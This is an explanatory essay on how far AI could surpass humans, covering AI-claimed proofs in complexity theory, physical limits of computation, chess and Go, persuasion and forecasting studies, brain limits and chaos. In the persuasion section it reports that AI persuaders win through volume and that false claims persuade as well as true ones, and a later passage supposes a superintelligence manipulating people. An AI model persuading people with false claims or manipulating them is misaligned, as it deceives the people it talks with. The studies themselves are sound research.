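Most limits in complexity theory are conjectures. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed an influential one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in 1999. It states that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The constant may be small, so clever algorithms can still help, but if ETH is true they can't make the exponent grow more slowly than n. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers have used it to argue that known algorithms for other problems are close to the best possible.

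On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved ETH, and Anthropic published its own disproof hours later. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, sets out OpenAI's result. The algorithm handles formulas whose conditions have any fixed number of variables, and it counts the solutions as well as determining whether one exists. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the formula's size, the number of steps is at most

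2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Divided by n, the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, which is exactly what ETH forbids.

Experts have largely accepted the result informally, but an independent review was still under way in early November. OpenAI had a computer check a slightly weaker version of the proof in Lean. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expected the proof to survive, but said people must still confirm that the statement checked in Lean matches the paper's claim. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". He also pointed to simpler versions of the proof that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted within days. These versions are better evidence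 than the companies' announcements because other researchers reworked the argument themselves.

Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise the review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years. In an AFP interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the outcome as open on 7 November.

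Even if the proof is right, nobody will solve real formulas faster because of it. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still about 0.46n for 10^100 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A randomised method from 1999 already has a lower exponent for 3-SAT, about 0.415n. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the exponent's slow decline.

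The disproof also leaves much of complexity theory unaffected. Fortnow notes that it gives no new results for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It does not settle P versus NP either. The many lower bounds that relied on ETH have lost their justification but may still be true. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara estimated that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

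An apparent limit may only reflect what people have managed to invent so far. People failed to refute ETH for 27 years, and then models from two companies refuted it in the same month.

### New proofs of hardness

A month later, AI models produced results in the opposite direction. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. Shortcuts make the determinant easy to compute, but Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but does not imply it.

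Anthropic's proof has passed checks by three independent verification programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). However, NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that no human mathematician had checked it, according to Anthropic's documentation.

OpenAI's next claim, on 24 November, matters for AI because most of the compute in neural networks goes to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and OpenAI now claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that means about 10^9 steps instead of 10^12, ignoring constant factors, which may be huge. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most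 surprised that a model could prove any lower bound above 2, since he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If the proof holds, no intelligence could find a method of multiplying matrices by ordinary arithmetic with a lower exponent.

Such proofs have been very rare. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that OpenAI's matrix paper also contains a lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to tell whether a list contains a duplicate. The bound grows slightly faster than the length of the list. The best earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to the input, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. After half a century of work, researchers still could not rule out that many seemingly hard problems had very small circuits. As of early December, specialists had not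 yet confirmed the new bound.

P versus NP remains officially open. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation in late November about unpublished breakthroughs that would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. A proof that P equals NP would create that risk only if it supplied an algorithm fast enough to use, and a proof that they differ would not create it at all. An algorithm that takes n^1,000 steps on an input of size n counts as fast in complexity theory but would be useless in practice.

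### How much computing physics allows

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The lost information must pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is kT·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules.

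Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, makes a convenient comparison. At its advertised peak, it performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and it draws about 1,000 watts. That is about 4.4 × 10^(−13) joules per operation. The distance to Landauer's limit depends on how many bits each operation has to erase:

| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy per operation | B200's energy use relative to the minimum |
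|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^(−21) J | about 150 million times |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10^(−20) J | about 10 million times |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10^(−18) J | about 150,000 times |

One bit is the most generous assumption. The figure of 16 comes from multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding a third, which turns 48 bits of input into 16 bits of output and so loses 32 bits over two operations. A conventional circuit also erases intermediate results at almost every gate, and 1,000 is a rough guess that includes those erasures. The chip's energy use is therefore about five to eight orders of magnitude above the limit. In practice the gap is wider, because chips rarely run at their peak rate and the comparison leaves out cooling and networking. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic change the energy figure by perhaps a factor of ten.

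If energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 each year, the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues give for compute per dollar, closing the gap would take about 30 to 45 years. Computers could in principle go beyond even this limit, because any computation can run reversibly, without erasing intermediate results. Computer scientists have known this since 1973, but nobody has built a practical large computer that works this way.

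Christiano used 10^40 operations as an example of a fixed amount of compute. At the B200's efficiency, performing them would take as much energy as the world now consumes in about seven million years. At Landauer's limit, with one bit erased per operation, it would take the world's consumption for about two and a half weeks.

Yet such gains do little for blind search. When each added variable doubles the work, a 150-million-fold improvement makes room for only about 27 more variables. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. Trying them all at room temperature, erasing just one bit per try, would take as much energy as nearly three trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes.

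The limits on speed and memory are much further away. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 6 × 10^33 per second for each joule. Hans Bremermann's older limit, which is based on mass, is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter (E = mc²) went into computing, the Margolus–Levitin limit would be about 5 × 10^50 steps per second. Even counting each operation as 1,000 steps, a B200 chip weighing one kilogram would be about 32 orders of magnitude slower. But a computer at this limit would be releasing the energy of a 20-megaton bomb inside its casing, so engineering problems will stop progress long before computers reach it.

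Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can store at most 2πRE / (ħc·ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a mass of one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A 100-terabyte solid-state drive holds 8 × 10^14 bits, about 27 orders of magnitude fewer. Yampolskiy considers physics a definite upper limit on intelligence, but says we are obviously far from running out of matter to build computers with.

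The speed of light already limits computers. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so in a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second, no signal can travel more than 15 centimetres per cycle. A signal needs at least 2,000 cycles to cross a 300-metre data centre, and more than 100 million to reach the far side of the Earth. These delays hardly affect work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying different encryption keys, but they slow down any chain of reasoning in which each step needs results from across the machine. A very large computer would therefore have to work more like an organisation of separate thinkers than a single fast mind. A compact computer would have shorter delays, but it would have trouble getting rid of its heat.

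Two other limits on Genewein and colleagues' list may restrict an AI system much sooner, because they concern what happens outside the computer. Some describable arrangements of matter are physically impossible, and the others take time and energy to build. Unless a simulation can replace them, experiments also take time that faster thinking can't shorten. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a system that thinks a million times faster than the doctors still has to wait five years for the result.

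## How far human ability lies below the ceiling

Most of the limits from logic and physics are far above anything people or machines can do today, so they don't show how much better than a person a machine could be at a particular task, such as playing chess, winning an argument or predicting an election. To find that out, we have to compare human performance with the ceiling for the task. Games are the easiest place to start, because researchers know the exact ceiling for a few of them.

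### Checkers and chess

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007, 18 years after starting the project, that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No program, however intelligent, can do better than draw against their program Chinook. The best human was close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, who dominated the game from the 1950s to the early 1990s, lost fewer than ten serious games in over 40 years. In 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33 against an earlier, imperfect version of Chinook.

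Nobody has solved chess, which has more than 10^44 positions, but the best programs are clearly far above the best people. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record, 2,882. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, has a rating above 3,600 on lists where programs play each other. The two scales don't match exactly, because these programs hardly ever play people. Taken at face value, a gap of 700 points means that Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from 100 games, which is three or four draws and a loss in all the others.

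It is harder to determine how far the programs are from perfect play. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, since draws become more common as play improves. When DeepMind's program AlphaZero played itself, about 88% of games were draws at one second per move and about 98% at one minute per move.

This limits the ratings too. Suppose today's best program would lose two games in 100 to a perfect player and draw the rest. It would score 49%, and by the formula above the perfect player would be only 7 rating points stronger. If chess is a draw, ratings at the top must flatten, because a program that hardly ever loses gets about half the points even against a perfect player.

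Searching further ahead also brings smaller gains as the search gets deeper. In 1982, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested versions of his chess machine Belle that looked different distances ahead. Going from four half-moves to five added more than 300 rating points, but going from eight to nine added only about 120, even though each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions to examine several times over.

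Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated the rating of a perfect chess player. They fitted a line relating people's ratings to the average size of their errors, as judged by a chess program, and extended it to zero errors, which gave a rating of roughly 3,600. This estimate is probably too low, because "zero errors" meant full agreement with a program from around 2010, and later programs beat that one easily.

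Some chess positions are far beyond human ability, even though the top players mostly draw with each other. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. In one of them, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence, and no grandmaster could find that win.

### Go

Go players had less idea how far they were from the ceiling. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. No one could tell from those wins how much room for improvement was left, and within a year the next version, AlphaGo Zero, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

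In Go, handicaps measure the gap between two players better than wins do. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, each worth roughly one free move. In January 2018, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art despite receiving a two-stone handicap. Researchers have solved Go only on very small boards, so nobody knows how many stones a perfect player could give him and still win.

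People then improved by studying the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had barely changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory, and players also tried more new moves. Players had plateaued because they lacked good teachers, though in 2015 the flat curve could have been mistaken for the limit of human ability, or even of the game.

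The best Go programs still have serious weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Its most successful trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. A perfect player could not lose this way, so KataGo must be well below the ceiling even though it is well above human professionals.

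### The claim that intelligence levels off

A few people think that intelligence approaches a limit and flattens out before reaching it. Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, suggests that there may be only finitely many knowable things and infinitely many unknowable ones. He points out that chess programs quickly overtook humans, but their progress then slowed at a rating of about 3,500. In September 2025, the neurosurgeon Jeff Arle published a paper titled *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis*.

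Howey expects machines to hit a limit "at some multiple beyond us", which would leave plenty of room for superintelligence. His chess example is weak evidence for a general limit, because ratings flatten in any game that is a draw with perfect play. Mathematics alone contains infinitely many things to know. For every whole number, for example, there is a provable fact about how it breaks down into primes. A stronger version of his argument would be that the *interesting* facts are finite, but he gives no reason to believe this.

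Curves of AI test scores also flatten, as any score with a maximum of 100% must at some point if systems keep improving. A flattening curve therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is levelling off, though people sometimes read it that way. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a recent example. When Epoch released its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before.

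The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can create a false ceiling, since even a perfect mathematician loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong. Still, no correction to the test could explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

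Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 can no longer rise, because the models have no problems left to solve on it, but their mathematical ability did not stop there. Genewein and colleagues list later results that FrontierMath doesn't capture, on problems with no answer key. They include a proof that solutions can break down in a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about the advantage of quantum computers. Some of these results are only proposed proofs.

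### Are people already near the limit at persuasion?

Games may be a poor guide to how far AI could surpass people at other tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that machines win at chess through speed, and that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. They think AI could "blow past" human performance in few real-world tasks. In many others, they say, most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the task itself, and people are already close to the limit.

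"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, could prepare for weeks and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

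In a second study, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved only slightly, to 9.7 points, and this gain could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in these two studies, including crowd workers who had won places through a tournament. None of the 318 estimates was as high as the average for AI.

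But the AI's arguments were apparently no better per word than the debaters'. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation largely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

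Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that skilled people argue about as well as AI does under the same constraints, but wrong to treat speed as irrelevant. No amount of coaching would let a person type 300 words in a second, so people face a limit in text conversations that AI doesn't.

The study doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one test with real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test that used a £20 bonus, since people often give to charity willingly. Persuading someone to empty their savings account is a different task, and nobody has tested whether AI can do it.

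The effects also faded. When researchers contacted the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Lasting persuasion may have a lower ceiling than the immediate results suggest, at least for a single conversation of about 14 minutes.

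### Are people already near the limit at forecasting?

A forecaster's error has two parts, and only one of them is avoidable. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

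The first part would remain even for a perfect forecaster. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, someone who says 80% gets an average score of 0.16, and someone who says 70% gets 0.17. A forecaster can be ten percentage points off and still score nearly as well as a perfect one. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second part is already small for trained people.

AI systems have caught up with these people very recently. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie:

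| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still did better than every AI program.

Other contests had similar results. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI programs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, though. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters,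 people with exceptional records of accurate prediction.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and that they worked largely alone, though teams do better than individuals. It also suspects that AI systems copy the odds on prediction markets, since the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, almost perfectly matched the market odds it was shown. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its first objection is sound, and the institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because its professionals made new forecasts each season. Good Judgment cited those professionals' large lead over AI as evidence that humans forecast better, but that lead has since vanished.

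Copying the market would still leave room for improvement. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compares forecasts for 16 US Senate races as they stood the day before the November 2026 elections. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket's was 0.101, where lower is better. The comparison included no AI, covered a small sample of races from one election, and was calculated before Alaska had a final result.

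The forecasting half of the prediction has held so far, since no contest has shown AI to be clearly better than the best trained people. But a tie in 2026 has two possible explanations. AI may have reached the same irreducible error as humans, or it may be level with them only briefly before surpassing them. If the scores stay near zero for several more years while the underlying models improve, the first explanation will become much more likely.

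Some evidence favours the second. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI programs still fail to read some web pages that people can read, and sometimes misapply probability. Both faults look fixable. AI also does in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI remains worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. That gap leaves AI room to improve up to the human level, but it is weak evidence of how much further AI could go.

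### The limits of brains

The reason human intelligence is at its present level also bears on how far it lies below the ceiling. If evolution stopped there because no better thinker is possible, machines would probably stop near the same level, but they might not if it stopped because of problems specific to brains.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, by the science writer Douglas Fox, describes several such problems. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. Larger brains need longer connections, which delay signals. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a growing share of a larger brain, leaving a smaller share for the cells that compute.

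Making the parts smaller also has a limit. Neurons produce electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny valves that sometimes open at random because of heat. A wide fibre has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres, a single channel can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that the brain's thinnest fibres are close to their physical limit.

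He expects this to cause diminishing returns rather than put a hard ceiling on the brain as a whole. Evolution has also produced ways around some of the problems. In most mammals, neurons grow as the brain grows, but in primates they stay small and tightly packed. Scientific American notes that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

None of these limits applies to computers in the same form. A data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. Signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast as those in the fastest nerves. Computers have physical limits of their own, but present chips are far from them. Brains also had to evolve from existing parts, while engineers can start again with a different design. We can therefore infer almost nothing about machines from the biological evidence, though it is good evidence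 that brains couldn't easily become much better.

### Other species and the role of culture

Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes are only distantly related, yet many of them seem to have reached roughly similar levels of intelligence. *Limits to Learning*, a post on an AI forum, takes this as a sign of a common limit, which it says humans escaped through culture. Because people imitate each other, discoveries accumulate over generations, and each child can learn in a few years what took thousands of years to find out. On this view, an individual human is hardly more intelligent than a chimpanzee, and the rest of the difference is knowledge passed down by others. The post's example is counting, since almost nobody would invent a number system alone, but nearly every child can learn one.

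Culture explains a lot. A modern engineer raised alone in a forest would not design a rocket. But the claim that the difference in ability between an individual human and a chimpanzee is close to zero goes too far. Around 1950, two psychologists raised a chimpanzee, Viki, at home like a human child, and after years of training she could say about four words. She had access to human culture but couldn't use much of it. The post itself accepts that human brains evolved to absorb culture quickly, and that is a large difference in ability.

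The similar plateaus also have a more ordinary explanation. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays adulthood, so evolution will stop enlarging it once the extra intelligence no longer adds enough surviving offspring to outweigh these drawbacks. This can happen far below any limit on what a brain could do.

If culture is the main reason for human success, AI may have an advantage. An AI system can copy what other systems have learned far more easily than people can teach each other, so its culture should accumulate faster. But *Limits to Learning* emphasises that new knowledge still comes from trial and error in the real world, which copying cannot replace.

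### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason for doubting that machines could surpass human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He extends Turing's work on computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also carry out any program step by step. If understanding something is a kind of computation, Deutsch reasons, then a person could in principle think any thought that a machine could. In his view, a superintelligence could be faster and have a better memory, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand.

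One weak point is the step from carrying out a program to understanding it. Someone could follow the rules of a translation program by hand and produce correct Chinese without understanding a word of it. People can also learn Chinese, as Deutsch would reply, but that doesn't mean they can learn *everything*. Human working memory holds only a handful of items at once. If an explanation makes sense only to someone who considers 10,000 interacting parts together, any human reader might follow every step and still not understand it.

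Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion leaves enormous room above human ability. A person doing one operation per second with a pencil would need about 71 million years to reproduce what Nvidia's B200 chip can do in one second. Someone who checked one line of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would finish in about 16 years. Humans could do both tasks in principle, but too slowly to be useful when time is limited.

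Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more practical version of universality. They say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI, because people have always absorbed new tools into their own abilities. By that standard, a machine could almost never count as more intelligent than people. As Genewein and colleagues point out, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and asking it for the answer. Their own definition avoids this by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. The person adds almost nothing to that team's performance, even if we count the result as human ability.

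### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that an AI system gets from running on a digital computer:

- It can read and write much faster than a person, and present models take in several books within seconds.
- More hardware can speed up its thinking or let it pursue many lines of thought at once.
- Its working memory can be far larger.
- It can move to a better computer and continue where it left off.
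- Operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or restore the copies.
- Copies can share their experience directly, without having to explain it in words.

These advantages grow as computers improve, while human brains stay the same. Training 1,000 human experts takes 1,000 times as much teaching as training one, but an AI system needs to learn a subject only once and can then be copied. Forecasting companies already make use of this when they give a system old information, have it predict events that have since happened, and repeat the process with different instructions. A human forecaster can't repeat the exercise this way because they can't forget the outcome.

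More speed and more copies do not necessarily produce better ideas. A thousand copies of a mediocre chess player would still lose to Carlsen if they all missed the same moves. In the persuasion experiments, however, which separated the effects of quantity and quality, the AI beat world champions through quantity alone. Extra search also makes a chess program stronger, but each increase helps less than the last.

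Digital hardware also has disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue computation, which brains partly use, could in principle need less energy. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's suggestion that humans form deep concepts because they can communicate only a little at a time. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data might never need such concepts, and might be worse at forming them. AI models seem to learn many of our concepts from human writing, but we don't yet know whether that is enough.

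Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. AI's speed and the ability to copy it support this conclusion more directly for groups than for a single system. For single systems, the strongest evidence comes from chess and Go, where one program can beat any human and the next version can beat that program.

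## Limits on prediction from chaos, noise and missing information

Human and AI forecasters may tie because both have reached an error that nobody can remove. Chaos can cause such an error because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Noise can too, because it is randomness that no measurement reveals in advance, such as when a radioactive atom will decay. In other cases, the useful information exists but nobody has recorded it. Thinking harder about the same data doesn't remove any of these errors, though an intelligent agent may find ways to collect better data or avoid having to predict.

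### How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

Ganguly's formula for the prediction horizon follows directly from the exponential growth of errors in a chaotic system. An initial error ε that grows at a rate λ reaches the largest tolerable error, δ, when ε·e^(λT) = δ. Without the formula's constant C, the horizon is therefore:

T = ln(δ/ε) / λ

The formula is easier to apply by counting doublings. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and meteorologists measure the starting state a thousand times more precisely. A thousand is about 2^10, so the error needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size, which takes about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

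The formula sets no maximum forecast length, but the returns from more precise measurements diminish very quickly. In a forecast for a year ahead, the initial error would double about 182 times, so it would have to start about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerable error. A faster computer or a perfect model of the atmosphere would not help with this, because neither makes the measurements more precise.

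### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, it hits the disk at a point where the surface is turned by at least d/R relative to the expected point. The reflection doubles this angle, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, its position is off by at least 2L/R × d, which is 5d.

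The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, whatever computer or equipment it had.

He relies partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to rule out more precise aim, but the principle allows greater precision for something as heavy as a pinball. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball gives a minimum error of about 10^(−17) metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Aiming that precisely would add only about ten predictable bounces, and heat and roughness in the metal would prevent anyone from doing it. The exact limit on the number of predictable bounces is debatable, but it is clearly low.

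In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that a superintelligence may have little or no advantage over people at tasks people can already do perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, or at tasks too hard for anyone to do well. They argue that chaos makes many predictions too hard in this way, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

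A chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its exact path is not. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some systems, however, the statistics also change chaotically.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or quite regularly. No one yet knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different decisions. If it does, Heninger and Johnson think that people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, and that a particular brain might be extremely difficult or impossible to simulate.

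### When better measurement stops helping

In pinball, better aim always lets you predict a few more bounces, until physics prevents further improvement. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that in some fluids, more precise measurement would eventually extend predictions by almost nothing. He considered flows in which small whirls disturb larger ones and errors grow faster at smaller scales. A mistake about a thundercloud, for example, grows much faster than a mistake about a storm system 1,000 km across.

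A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that errors in systems 1,000 km across take five days to ruin the forecast. Errors in systems half that size first have to spread to the 1,000 km scale, which takes 63% as long, and each further halving of the scale takes 63% as long as the one before. (This ratio comes from a standard theory of turbulence.) Observing the atmosphere in finer detail then has the following effect:

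| Smallest systems measured correctly | Days added | Total horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5.0 | 5.0 days |
| 500 km | 3.1 | 8.1 days |
| 250 km | 2.0 | 10.1 days |
| 125 km | 1.2 | 11.4 days |
| Every scale, however small | – | 13.5 days |

The total approaches 13.5 days but never exceeds it. Each improvement in measurement adds less time than the last, whereas with ordinary chaos a thousandfold improvement always adds the same number of days. In Lorenz's own model, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest atmospheric patterns for a few weeks.

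The physicist Tim Palmer calls this the "real" butterfly effect, a fixed time horizon for prediction that applies no matter how small the initial uncertainty is (*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, 2024). But Lorenz did not prove that the real atmosphere has such a horizon. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to his model has been that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) described it as an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations have such a horizon, but found support for the effect in weather simulations and real forecasts, as long as the disturbances are not microscopically small.

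### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The traditional limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. This figure came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though Lorenz often gets the credit. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later simulations, summarised in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), put the limit slightly higher, at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

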